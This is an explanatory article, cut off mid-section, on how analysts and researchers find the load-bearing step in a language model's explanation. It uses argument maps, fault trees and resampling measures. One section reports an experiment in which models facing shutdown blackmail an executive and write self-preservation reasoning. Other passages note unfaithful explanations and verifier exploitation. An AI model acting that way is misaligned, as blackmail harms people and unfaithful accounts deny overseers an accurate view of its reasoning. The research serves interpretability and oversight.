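# Training models to identify and check the load-bearing step in their own explanations

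## What is a load-bearing step?

A load-bearing step is a step in a language model's explanation that must be correct for the answer to hold, unlike steps that could be false without undermining the answer. An explanation here is any stated chain of reasons for a conclusion, whether the model writes it before or after the answer. A step is one premise, inference or calculation in that chain, usually a sentence or a short paragraph. Researchers want to know whether models can identify load-bearing steps in their own explanations, whether training improves this ability, and whether checking a load-bearing step does more good than spreading the same effort over every step.

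Take a shop whose servers go down on a Tuesday. The owner asks a model for the cause. The model concludes that Tuesday's software update caused the outage, and gives four reasons:

- The outage began at 14:05.
- The shop's engineers installed the update at 14:00.
- Nothing else changed in that window.
- The update touched the payments module, as both the release notes and the list of changed files show.

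Some of these steps would overturn the conclusion if they were false. The two times matter mainly for their order. If the outage began at 14:07, little would change, but if it began at 13:40, the update could not have caused it. "Nothing else changed" matters more than it first seems to. If a security certificate had expired at 14:03, the timing would fit two causes, and the explanation would no longer single out the update. The update might still be to blame, but the model would have lost its grounds for saying so, which is all "overturn" means here. The release notes matter less, because even if they were wrong, the list of changed files would still show that the update touched payments.

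### Load-bearing and vulnerable

A step is load-bearing if its failure would overturn the conclusion, other things equal. It is vulnerable if it has a substantial chance of being wrong, whether or not anything depends on it. The installation time is load-bearing but hardly vulnerable, assuming the system logs it automatically. The release notes are vulnerable, because people write them by hand and forget things, but the conclusion does not depend on them. "Nothing else changed" is both load-bearing and vulnerable. A single log entry can show that something happened at 14:00 but not that nothing else did, and the model may not have looked for other changes. This step is the weakest link, meaning the one most likely to be wrong among those the conclusion needs.

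The pairing of "load-bearing" with "vulnerable" comes from strategic planning. James Dewar used the two terms to sort the assumptions behind a plan in his 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning*. He and Morlie Levin had started the method in 1987 at RAND, an American policy research institute, to solve a planning problem for the US Army. The test for a load-bearing assumption is older than the term. An earlier RAND report, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), called an assumption "important" if "its negation would lead to significant changes in the current operations or plans". It counted an assumption as vulnerable if some plausible event within the planning period would make it fail.

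The report's Army examples show how much "load-bearing" differs from "important" in the everyday sense. One assumption was that the Army would fight alongside other nations' forces. The Army had spent a lot of money and effort preparing for that, but its operations would stay the same if it fought alone, so the assumption was not load-bearing. The assumption that American long-range weapons would be effective was load-bearing, because the planned doctrine was in serious trouble without it. An explanation can mislead in the same way, by spending most of its words on a point that its conclusion doesn't depend on.

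Dewar uses a dinner for two to show that an assumption can be load-bearing whether or not it is vulnerable. The dinner depends on the guest being available, whoever the guest is, so that assumption is always load-bearing. It may be very vulnerable on a first date but is probably safe on a spouse's birthday.

The same test applies to explanations if we ask about the conclusion where the planners asked about the plan. It is hard to apply in both cases because the assumptions that matter may be implicit. When Dewar and colleagues examined a draft Army doctrine, they and its writers agreed on 23 underlying assumptions, eight of them implicit. In the sample of the list that the report prints, only the implicit ones were arguably important. The outage explanation also implicitly assumes that the clock used to record the outage agrees with the one used to record the installation. If one of them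 runs ten minutes fast, the order of events may reverse. A model will miss this assumption if it looks for the load-bearing step only among the sentences it wrote.

### Four steps that need not coincide

So far the question has been what the conclusion logically depends on. Three similar-sounding questions often have different answers: which step caused the model to give its answer, which step contains the first error, and which step the model marks as least certain.

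In a longer version of the outage explanation, all four can be different steps. Suppose it opens with the wrong version number for the update, a harmless first error. Later the model writes that the release notes may be out of date, marking them as the least certain step. The logically load-bearing and vulnerable step is still "nothing else changed". The causal step might be the sentence about the payments module, if the model could have blamed either the update or a traffic surge before writing it but would have blamed the update almost every time afterward. A reader deciding whether to believe the conclusion should check for other changes, while the payments sentence would help explain why this model blamed the update.

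Real models show the same separations. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each step of a model's reasoning changed its chance of reaching the answer it finally gave. In one geometry solution, the model twice stopped to doubt itself in nearly the same words. Doubting the coordinates of one point, which exposed a sign error, raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%, while a general doubt about the problem setup did not change it. Expressions of doubt also don't reliably track the model's state. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) describes a test in which a change of framing shifted models' reports about their own state while their functional state stayed the same.

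A step can also be wrong without determining the answer. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took correct solutions by Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small open model from Google, corrupted one step, cut the text off there and made the model continue. In about 28% of some 21,000 continuations, the model followed the corrupted step to a wrong answer. In the rest, it reached the right answer, either by openly correcting the mistake or by carrying on as if the mistake were not there. The share it followed ranged from 4% on school arithmetic problems to 41% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The experimenters planted these errors, however, and a model may well be worse at recovering from a mistake it was inclined to make itself.

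The term "load-bearing" is easy to misread in this literature. Jia and Mu use it in the causal sense, for text that constrains what the model writes next, as do other recent papers. Du and colleagues call a step "consequential" if it measurably changes the chance of a given answer, which avoids confusing the causal question with the logical one.

### Why a tidy explanation can miss the cause

The clearest example comes from researchers at the AI company Anthropic, who traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model ran two paths in parallel, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the full account, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large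 language model* (2025) summarizes it.

That explanation is a sound argument for the answer, but it doesn't describe how the model got there. Carrying the 1 is load-bearing in the argument, since without the carry the sum comes to 85. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic on its own. If so, it learned the two skills separately, and its explanations need not match how it reaches its answers.

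A model can also guess a conclusion first and then look for evidence to support it. For example, it might guess "the update" as soon as it reads the word in the owner's message, then collect facts that fit. *AbductionBench* (2026), a test of reasoning from evidence to the best explanation, uses a judge model to score the direction of each step: 1 if the step moves from the evidence towards an explanation, 0 if it starts from a guess and defends it, and 0.5 if it does both or the direction is unclear. This score can flag a suspicious passage, but it measures only the written argument, and a model could write an argument that moves from evidence to conclusion after it had already settled on the conclusion. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives other reasons an explanation may not match how the model decided, including the model's tendency to agree with the user and the possibility that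 asking for an explanation changes the decision itself.

Explanations still provide some evidence about causes. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that reading a model's explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on a slightly altered question. This held for all 18 models tested, with explanations closing between 11% and 37% of the gap to perfect prediction. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. But 5–15% of explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run into four men and swerving into four women. It stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. With the sexes swapped, it swerved. Its stated argument rested entirely on that principle, but something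 else evidently helped determine the choice.

When a model says it rejected an option because the option's profile lacked some fact, one way to test the reason is to supply that fact. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) ran this test. One model ruled out a film because the profile did not mention the director's death. It switched to that film when Rastogi added a sentence giving a date of death, but not when the added sentence was irrelevant and of similar length. Among three small models choosing from four options, the missing fact shifted choices more than irrelevant text did, but this result did not repeat with six options or with another set of models. About 32% of the complaints that named a specific missing fact were wrong, because the profile already contained it.

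### Reasoning traces, rewards and verifiers

Many current models write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before they answer. The small models that Du and colleagues studied wrote dozens of steps in their ordinary mode and hundreds, sometimes more than a thousand, in their "thinking" mode. Writing the trace before the answer only partly avoids the problems of after-the-fact explanation. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interrupted the model Qwen3-4B after each sentence of its trace and made it answer immediately. Its answer changed at some point in only 32% of questions. This figure probably understates what the traces do, because for multiple-choice questions the method records only the model's top choice, so it misses steps that take the model from leaning toward an answer to being nearly certain of it.

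Developers commonly train such models by reinforcement learning from answer correctness. A program compares the model's final answer with the known one, and training makes attempts that ended correctly more likely in future. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a practical guide to this training, describes it as checking the destination and skipping the path. Nobody has to know the right reasoning in advance, but the reward doesn't depend on whether the model's reasoning was sound or whether the model used it. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small model this way on 40 kinds of task, and on 19 of them its answers came to depend less on its written reasoning. Dependence rose reliably only where training had lifted accuracy by more than 50 points. They suspect that the model could do many of the other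 tasks without written reasoning. Where the written reasoning ended up mattering little, training the model to answer directly worked about as well.

A verifier is a program or another model that does the judging. In mathematics it may do little more than compare two numbers, but the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a correct answer in an unexpected format may fail the match. Judging an answer is different from judging the steps behind it. In the outage case, the engineers could judge the answer by removing the update and seeing whether the servers recover, but to judge a step they would have to search the records for other changes. The answer can be right even if the step is wrong, since the update may have caused the outage even though a certificate also expired.

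A process reward model is a verifier trained to score each step. *VeriGate* (2026), a paper on combining step scores with rewards for answers, notes that answer rewards are reliable when the verifier is, but don't show which steps helped. It describes step scores as far more informative, but they come from a learned model, which can be biased or badly calibrated and which the model being trained can learn to exploit.

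### Finding, checking and revising

To examine its own load-bearing step, a model must be able to find the step, check it, and revise the conclusion if the step fails. In the outage case, finding the step means picking "nothing else changed" rather than the release notes, even if the release notes look doubtful. Rereading the explanation isn't enough to check the claim, because the claim is clear and consistent with everything around it, and any evidence against it would be in a certificate record that the explanation never mentions. If the claim fails, the model might revise its conclusion to "the update or the certificate" until someone tests which one caused the outage.

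Both the logical and the causal questions matter when a model revises its explanation. If the model reached the answer "the update" by reasoning that "nothing else changed", learning that this sentence is wrong should make it doubt the answer. If it had already settled on the update and wrote the sentence as support, it can admit the mistake, find another reason and keep its conclusion.

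## How can analysis find the premise a conclusion depends on?

An analyst can work out what a conclusion logically depends on by diagramming the argument, listing the failures that would defeat it, and estimating how likely each failure is. The diagramming comes mostly from philosophy teaching, and the other two steps come from reliability engineering. This method doesn't show what caused a model to reach the conclusion.

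### Drawing the argument

Argument mapping means drawing an argument as a tree, usually with the conclusion at the top and the reasons beneath it. The most important convention is how to group premises. In the version that Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018) taught to students at Princeton and describe in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, two claims form a single reason if each must be plausible for either to support the conclusion, and separate reasons if each supports the conclusion without the other.

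In the outage explanation, the two times support the conclusion only together. The outage's start at 14:05 doesn't point to the update unless we also know that the engineers installed the update at 14:00. The release notes and the list of changed files are separate reasons, because either alone would show that the update changed the payments module.

A map can also include premises that the argument needs but the text omits, which students draw with dashed borders. In Cullen and colleagues' sample map, two of the seven premises are not in the text. The outage explanation also needs an unstated premise, that a fault in the payments module can take the servers down. Without it, the payments claim describes the update but does not help explain the outage.

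The map should also include objections, attached to the part of the argument they challenge. In *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, Pollock (2001) distinguishes objections that give a reason to deny the conclusion from those that only deny that the stated reason supports it. If an object looks red but stands under a red light, its appearance is no longer a good reason to call it red, though it may well be red. An expired security certificate would likewise undercut the reasoning in the outage explanation, even though its conclusion could still be true.

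### From a map to a list of failures

The grouping of premises translates directly into logic. Premises that work only together become an AND, and premises that work separately become an OR. Leaving unstated assumptions aside for now, the outage explanation becomes this AND/OR tree:

- The update caused the outage, if ALL of these hold:
  - The outage began at 14:05.
  - The engineers installed the update at 14:00.
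  - Nothing else changed in that window.
  - The update touched the payments module, if EITHER of these holds:
    - The release notes are right.
    - The list of changed files is right.

Engineers draw the same kind of tree for failures. They start from an unwanted event, such as the loss of a spacecraft, and work backward to the combinations of faults that could cause it. In *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, a manual written for NASA, Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) explain how to convert between a tree of failures and a tree of successes, which involves swapping the ANDs and ORs. In the same way, the outage argument fails if any one of its four branches fails, but the payments branch fails only if both sources are wrong.

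From the failure tree an analyst can read off the minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a smallest set of failures that defeats the conclusion, so that taking any failure out of the set would let the conclusion stand. The outage explanation has four:

- the outage time is wrong
- the installation time is wrong
- something else changed
- the release notes and the list of changed files are both wrong

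IEEE's page *Fault Tree Analysis* calls a minimal cut set with one member a single point of failure. The equivalent in an explanation is a load-bearing step. The conclusion needs at least one of the two sources on the payments module, but neither is load-bearing while the other holds. A model that has to name a single load-bearing step can't report this dependence.

The two sources also protect the argument only if they can go wrong separately. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn about cut sets whose members are alike, such as several identical valves, because one manufacturing defect could disable them all. If a script generated the shop's release notes from the list of changed files, one mistake in the list would make both sources wrong.

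Fault trees give some reason to hope that checking a few steps is enough. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, often only 10% to 20% of the basic events in a tree contribute significantly to the probability of the unwanted event. But these trees describe engineered systems with deliberate backups, and a model's explanation may have none.

### Why "critical path" is a poor comparison

The load-bearing steps of an explanation are somewhat like the critical path in project scheduling, which is the longest chain of tasks in which each task has to wait for the one before it. The length of that chain determines how soon the project can finish. Suppose the shop removes the update, which takes one hour, and then tests the servers, which takes three. Meanwhile, someone spends two hours writing to customers. The critical path is removal and testing, which take four hours in total, so the letter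 can run two hours late without delaying the project.

An argument resembles a schedule only in that trouble on the critical path affects the outcome. In a schedule, the longest chain of tasks sets the date and shorter chains have slack, but in an argument every branch the conclusion needs is critical, however short it is. "Nothing else changed" is a branch with only one step, yet the argument fails without it, just as it would if a branch of fifty steps broke. Backups also differ from tasks off the critical path. The letter to customers is off that path but still has to go out, whereas the owner could drop the release notes and the argument would lose almost nothing.

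### Numbers for the outage

Cut sets show which failures would defeat the conclusion but not how likely each one is. Suppose the owner gives the outage time a 0.99 chance of being right, the installation time 0.98, "nothing else changed" 0.80, and each source on the payments module 0.90. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the premises fail independently.

The probability that both payments sources are wrong is 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, so the payments claim holds with probability 0.99. The whole argument then holds with probability 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.80 × 0.99, or about 0.77. The conclusion could still be true if the argument fails, because the update might be to blame even when one of the premises is false.

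Birnbaum importance measures how much a conclusion depends on one premise. It is the conclusion's probability if the premise is true minus its probability if the premise is false. Wolfram's software documentation page *BirnbaumImportance* describes it, for machines, as the reliability gained by replacing a failed component with a perfect one. In the outage example, the conclusion's probability is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.99, or about 0.96, if nothing else changed and zero if something did, so that premise has an importance of about 0.96. The importance of the release notes is only 0.08. The conclusion's probability is about 0.78 if they are right and about 0.70 if they are wrong, because the list of changed files still supports it.

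Multiplying the importance by the chance that the premise is false gives a score for how much there is to gain from checking it.

| Premise | Chance it is true | Birnbaum importance | Importance × chance it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage began at 14:05 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.008 |
| Update installed at 14:00 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.016 |
| Nothing else changed | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.19 |
| Release notes are right | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.008 |
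| List of changed files is right | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.008 |

The premise to check is "nothing else changed", which scores about twelve times higher than the next premise. A premise's score is also how much the conclusion's probability would rise if the owner became certain of that premise. If a search of the records thorough enough to settle the matter found no other change, the probability would rise from 0.77 to 0.96. If a search did find another change, the argument would fail. Confirming the installation time would raise the probability only from 0.77 to 0.78.

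The owner needs both halves of the score, importance and doubt. Ranked by importance alone, the two times would come almost as high as "nothing else changed", although both times are nearly certain. Ranked by doubt alone, the release notes would come before the installation time because they are five times as likely to be wrong, but the installation time has twice the score. Among premises that the conclusion cannot do without, the score just ranks them from least to most certain, so the calculation is more useful when some premises have backups.

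The result doesn't depend on the exact figures. "Nothing else changed" stays in first place until its probability reaches 0.98, the same as the installation time. If the owner allows a 50% chance that the update is to blame even when something else did change, the premise's score falls to about 0.10, which is still more than five times the next highest. A hidden link between the two payments sources would matter more. If one copies the other, the conclusion's probability drops to 0.70 and the payments claim moves into second place with a score of 0.08.

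An analyst without estimates can still compare premises by counting how often each one decides the outcome. For any one premise, the other four can be true or false in 16 combinations. "Nothing else changed" and the two times each decide the outcome in three of those combinations, and the two payments sources each decide it in one.

### The weakest premise or the product?

The figure of 0.77 comes from multiplying probabilities, a method Pollock rejects. He defends the weakest-link principle, under which an argument with no counterarguments is exactly as strong as its weakest premise or inference. For the outage, this gives 0.80 instead of 0.77, but the gap is much larger for long arguments. If a conclusion needs 100 independent premises, each with a probability of 0.99, the minimum is 0.99 and the product is 0.37. Pollock thinks this refutes the product method, because an engineer building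 a bridge will readily calculate the size of a girder from a hundred independent measurements.

Pollock's bridge example is less persuasive than it looks, because engineers build in safety margins. A slightly wrong measurement does not make the girder too weak, and the conclusion depends on few of the hundred measurements. Pollock also assumes from the start that deduction always leads from justified beliefs to a justified belief, which anyone who thinks that small doubts add up will deny.

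A lottery with a million tickets illustrates the disagreement. It seems reasonable to expect any given ticket to lose, but not to expect all of them to lose. Pollock answers that because we know some ticket must win, we have an equally strong counterargument against each prediction. This works because we know in advance that the predictions can't all be true. We don't know that about a hundred ordinary premises, yet if they are independent and each is 99% likely to be true, there is a 63% chance that at least one is false.

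Which rule is defensible depends on how the premises fail. The product is right if the numbers are probabilities and the premises fail independently. The minimum is right if the premises are all true or all false together, as a hundred readings from one log might be if the only likely error is in the log. However the premises are related, the chance that all of them are true is at most the minimum and at least one minus the sum of their individual chances of being false. For the outage, taking the payments claim at 0.99, that range is 0.76 to 0.80. For the hundred premises it is 0 to 0.99. The choice of rule therefore barely matters for a short explanation with one doubtful premise, but it matters a great deal for a reasoning trace with hundreds of steps.

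Taking the minimum also makes sense when scores only rank steps from more to less trustworthy, since multiplying such scores has no clear meaning. Some process reward models rate a whole solution by its lowest-scoring step.

Pollock also denies that separate reasons for a conclusion add up. He uses only the stronger one, which would leave the payments claim at 0.90 rather than 0.99. He argues that a second witness makes a claim more likely when people speak independently, but less likely in a community where people back each other up only when they are lying. He would have the owner estimate directly how often a claim is true when both documents make it. If the payments claim is at 0.90, it is the weakest premise after "nothing else changed", so the owner should check it second. If it is at 0.99, the owner should check the installation time second instead.

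### Does mapping improve people's reasoning?

Many of the early studies of argument mapping had no control group. *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (van Gelder, 2015) pooled 26 studies that tested students before and after a one-semester course. Scores rose by about 0.7 standard deviations, or 0.85 in the 15 studies where mapping was the main activity. By a common rule of thumb, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. Van Gelder, who has developed mapping software, points out that students gain about 0.11 standard deviations in a semester at university anyway, and that no one had run a large randomized trial.

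Students also improve when they take other critical-thinking courses. Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical Thinking as an Instructional Goal* (2023) breaks down the results of a large meta-analysis by study design. The average effect was 0.39 in before-and-after studies, 0.33 in comparisons without random assignment and 0.30 in true experiments. The mapping studies' 0.7 is still impressive next to 0.39, which comes from the same kind of study. However, the students and tests were different, and many of the mapping studies used a test that Cullen and colleagues criticize as unreliable.

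Cullen and colleagues used a better test and added a control group of 56 students. Over several years, 105 first-year students took a 12-week seminar in which they mapped arguments from philosophy papers, with about five and a half hours of homework a week and detailed feedback. On logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test, seminar students gained 2.6 correct answers and the control group gained 0.5, a difference of 0.71 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 1.04). A grader who did not know who had written each essay also rated 15 essays by seminar students 0.87 standard deviations higher than 44 from a lecture course.

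Students were not assigned at random, and the seminar group started slightly behind. Adjusting for starting scores reduces its advantage to about 1.5 questions. A bigger limitation is that the control students had no training in argument analysis, so the study can't separate the effect of drawing maps from that of practicing hard with good teachers.

*The promotion of critical thinking skills through argument mapping* (2011) reports a smaller trial that tested mapping and outlining separately. Over eight weeks, 81 psychology students learned to map arguments, learned to outline them in indented text, or served as controls. The mapping students beat the control group on evaluation and inductive reasoning, and the outlining students beat it on analysis and inductive reasoning. The mapping and outlining groups did not differ significantly. With fewer than 30 students per group on average, the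 trial could easily have missed a modest difference, but it doesn't support the idea that the boxes and arrows themselves produce the improvement.

Later research has not settled the matter. *Charting the field* (2025), a review of 45 studies of mapping in higher education, found that 34 compared groups without random assignment and 26 had fewer than 50 participants. Overall, the evidence suggests that sustained practice in spelling out the structure of arguments helps people reason, and that drawing the maps may be optional. None of these scores separately measures the ability to pick out the premise that a conclusion depends on.

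### Maps built by language models

If the drawing is optional, a model could do the same work in text by listing the earlier steps that each step relies on. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) tested this on mathematics in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs*. They define a step's premises as a set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it, but would not be if any one were removed. Earlier work required the solving model to name its premises in a special format, whereas in this method a model adds them to an ordinary solution afterward.

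The method has three stages:

1. For each step, a model picks out the premises from the steps before it.
2. The model checks the step for mathematical errors on its own, then checks whether it follows from its premises, without seeing the rest of the solution.
3. A program follows the links and marks every step that is sound in itself but relies on a wrong one. Mukherjee and colleagues call this an "accumulation error".

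The third stage makes the map more informative than a search for the first error, because a later step that doesn't rely on the mistake still counts as correct.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested the method on solutions written by a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to problems from four collections, ranging from school arithmetic to competition mathematics. From each collection they took 50 solutions with correct answers and 50 with wrong ones, and they had GPT-4o create more wrong solutions by inserting errors into correct ones. Another OpenAI model, o1-preview, supplied the reference labels. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 71 and disagreed with four of the premise labels and five of the error labels.

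The larger models found most of the premises in the reference labels. Llama 3.1 70B found 96% to 98% of them, depending on the collection, and GPT-4o found 90% to 94%. They also added links that the labels did not contain, which made up about 30% of each model's links on competition problems. Asking about each pair of steps separately led to more of these extra links, because the models tended to list premises of premises.

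Models also classified steps as correct or mistaken more accurately when they checked each step against only its premises instead of everything before it. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 69% to 80% on school problems and from 67% to 76% on competition problems. All seven models improved on all four collections, except Llama 3.1 8B, which fell from 60% to 55% on competition problems.

The gains varied by type of step. In school problems that the solver had got wrong, Llama 3.1 70B's detection of ordinary errors rose from 61% to 75%, and of accumulation errors from 12% to 58%. Much of the gain on accumulation errors comes from the design, since a program finds them automatically once the model has found the original mistake. False alarms also increased, as accuracy on correct steps fell from 97% to 89%. Planted errors were easier to find than real ones. On school problems, GPT-4o scored 87% on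 solutions with planted errors and 65% on solutions that had gone wrong naturally, so tests that rely on planted errors probably overstate how well the checker finds real errors.

These were models from 2024, and current ones may well identify the links between steps more accurately. A more lasting problem is that the format suits checking steps better than ranking them. Mukherjee and colleagues still check every step, and they don't use the links to choose which step matters most. They care more about missing premises than extra ones, because a checker can ignore an extra premise. In a ranking, though, an extra link can make an unimportant remark look load-bearing.

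Redundant premises can also make this analysis misleading. Either the release notes or the list of changed files is enough to verify the payments claim, so a smallest set of premises contains only one of them, and the claim appears to depend on that one.

### Assumptions missing from the map

The main weakness of all these methods is that they can't rank an assumption nobody wrote down. Mukherjee and colleagues choose premises only from earlier steps, which rules out unstated ones. Argument maps have dashed boxes for unstated premises, but someone still has to think of the premises. Stamatelatos and colleagues caution that a fault tree covers only the faults its analyst considers realistic. Military planners had the same problem in Assumption-Based Planning, where the assumptions that mattered tended to be implicit.

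The outage calculation has this flaw because it leaves out the assumption that the two clocks agree, which amounts to giving that assumption a probability of 1. If the owner instead gives it a probability of 0.90, the conclusion's probability drops from 0.77 to 0.69, and the assumption becomes the second most important thing to check. Below 0.80, it would be the most important.

One way to look for missing assumptions is to suppose that every written premise is true and the conclusion is false, then ask how that could happen. Perhaps the clocks disagree, or a surge of customers overloaded the servers without anyone at the shop changing anything. A fault tree works backward from a failure in the same way. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend that direction partly because people agree more easily on what counts as failure than on what counts as success. The method still depends on what the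 analyst knows, since someone who doesn't know that the shop's logs use two clocks won't think to ask whether they agree.

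## How is a step's effect on a model's answer measured?

Researchers measure a step's effect by comparing how often a model reaches each answer with and without the step. They may cut the reasoning trace just before and just after the step, replace the step, or delete it. Some then make the model answer immediately, while others let it continue reasoning. The same step can look decisive under one method and irrelevant under another.

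### Forced answers and resampling

The method that takes less compute is to force an answer. The experimenter cuts the trace after a step, adds words such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and records what the model writes next. This works badly for plans, because a plan affects the answer through the calculations that follow it, and the model is forced to answer before doing them.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used resampling instead, which means cutting a trace at some point and letting the model continue to the end many times. For each sentence they compared 100 continuations from just before it with 100 from just after it. They call the difference between the two sets of answers resampling importance:

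resampling importance = KL(answers from before the sentence ‖ answers from after it)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all the answers, where p is an answer's probability in the first distribution and q is its probability in the second.

A continuation from before the sentence may simply contain the same sentence again in other words, and then the comparison reveals little. Counterfactual importance therefore uses only the continuations that say something different at that point:

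counterfactual importance = KL(answers when the model writes a different sentence ‖ answers when it writes this one)

Two sentences count as different if a small model that compares meanings rates their similarity below the median for the dataset.

Bogdan and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, on ten competition-style mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They used one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem, averaging 144 sentences per trace. Sentences in which the model made a plan or expressed doubt, including those where it backtracked, had the highest counterfactual importance. Calculations and recalled facts scored lower, although they made up about half of all sentences. When importance was measured with forced answers instead, calculations scored highest. Plans and doubts also had the highest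 counterfactual importance in an 8-billion-parameter model tested on the same ten problems.

One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary, which takes three digits, and each of the other four 6s takes four. It is easy to get 20 by counting four binary digits for every 6. The model first headed toward 20, and its chance of ending up at 19 fell between sentences 6 and 12. In sentence 13 it decided to convert the number to decimal, and the chance rose sharply. The conversion gave 419,430, from which the model worked out 19 some 20 to 30 sentences later. Forcing the model to answer at sentence 13 didn't reveal that sentence's importance, because the model had a plan by then but no result.

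Counterfactual importance has two main weaknesses. First, many calculations are so predictable that the model writes nearly the same thing every time, which leaves few different continuations to compare. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimates become unreliable when there are fewer than about ten. Second, Du and colleagues point out that KL doesn't show which answer a sentence makes more likely. If a model is evenly split between 19 and 20, a sentence that moves it to 90% for 19 scores 0.51, and so does one that moves it to 90% for 20.

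### When a removed idea comes back

Replacing a sentence doesn't necessarily remove its content, because the model may make the same point later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore developed a stricter measure, counterfactual++ importance, in *Thought Branches*. It has the same formula, but a continuation counts as lacking the step only if nothing similar appears anywhere in the rest of the trace. To get such continuations, they resampled each time the content came back. The number of rounds this took is the step's resilience.

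They tested four larger open models in a scenario where an AI system learns that a company is about to shut it down and that the executive responsible is having an affair. For each model, they took 20 traces that ended in blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after one to four rounds, and removing them hardly changed what the model did (a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect. The ordinary counterfactual measure had given all kinds of sentences similar scores.

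The result for plans is less informative than it looks because the measure selects traces by what happens later. A trace in which nothing resembling a blackmail plan ever appears is unlikely to end in blackmail, whatever the first planning sentence contributed. The measure therefore mixes the effect of the removed sentence with the effect of whatever kept the idea from returning. The self-preservation finding is harder to explain this way, since even removing the idea completely made little difference. But that finding concerns only what the models wrote, and Macar and colleagues don't treat it as proof that self-preservation played no part.

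The same experiments showed that a replacement sentence's effect depends on its source. When Macar and colleagues inserted doubts or ethical concerns they had written themselves or taken from other traces, the blackmail rate barely changed. Sentences the model itself had produced at that point had larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. Models seem to ignore or quickly override text that doesn't fit what they were writing. Tests that edit a trace by hand, including those that plant errors in it, may therefore understate how much the model's own steps matter.

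### Advantage

Advantage avoids the problem of direction by following a single answer. It is the chance of reaching that answer once the model has written the step, minus the chance just before, when the model could still write something else:

advantage = P(answer | trace up to and including the step) − P(answer | trace up to the step)

A step's effect can be measured on the correct answer or on the answer the model originally gave. Du and colleagues mostly use the model's original answer because they want to explain what the model did, right or wrong.

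In the geometry solution described earlier, the doubt that exposed the sign error had an advantage of 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42. With 50 continuations from each place, roughly 26 reached the answer from before the step and 47 from after it. The similar-sounding general doubt had an advantage of about zero.

A difference of 0.42 is far too large to be sampling error, but smaller ones are hard to detect. When the chance is near 50%, the sampling error on a difference between two sets of 50 continuations is about 0.10. Testing each step separately would also produce many false alarms in a trace with hundreds of steps. Du and colleagues therefore look for places where the chance shifts and then stays at its new level, which lets them pool the continuations from neighboring steps. They call a step consequential if they are at least 95% confident that it changed the chance by more than 0.10.

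By this standard, only about 2% of steps were consequential in the ordinary responses of Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest of the three models tested, and fewer in its thinking mode. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, and the main data were ten responses to each of 180 mathematics problems. In correct responses, expressions of doubt were often consequential, as Bogdan and colleagues had found. In thinking mode, so were calculations, which they had not found. In wrong responses, the step that stated the final answer was most often consequential. The model seems to have often made up a wrong answer at the end instead of deriving it from earlier steps.

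Advantage has a blind spot for predictable steps. The chance before the step already includes all the continuations in which the model goes on to write that very step. If q is the chance that it would do so anyway, then:

advantage = (1 − q) × (chance of the answer with the step − chance with something else in its place)

Suppose the model reaches the answer 94% of the time with a step and 10% of the time without it, but writes the step 95% of the time. The step's advantage is 0.05 × 0.84, or about 0.04, which is too small to count as consequential. Counterfactual importance would compare the 94% with the 10%, but only about five of every 100 continuations would omit the step and could be used to estimate the 10%.

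All these measures require a lot of computation. Sampling 100 continuations for each sentence of a 144-sentence trace produces 14,400 continuations. The traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged about 4,200 tokens (words or parts of words), so if a typical continuation is half that long, measuring one trace takes about 30 million tokens. Macar and colleagues call this the main limitation of resampling, and consider the method better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model as it works. Du and colleagues left out thinking traces of more than 600 steps, about a fifth of the total. The amount of computation also helps explain why so much of this work uses small models and a few problems.

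### Deleting steps

A simpler test is to delete a step and see whether the model still reaches the right answer. If it does, the step is removable. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, use this to look for the smallest set of steps that still works. They delete steps in turn, then make the model answer from what is left. The remaining text has to pass two tests.

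The first is sufficiency, the share of correct answers in five tries, which must be at least 0.8. On its own this test has a trivial solution, because the single sentence "The answer is 19" is enough for the model to answer 19. The second test, attainability, asks whether the model would plausibly have written the shortened text. It uses perplexity, which is higher the less probable a text is under the model:

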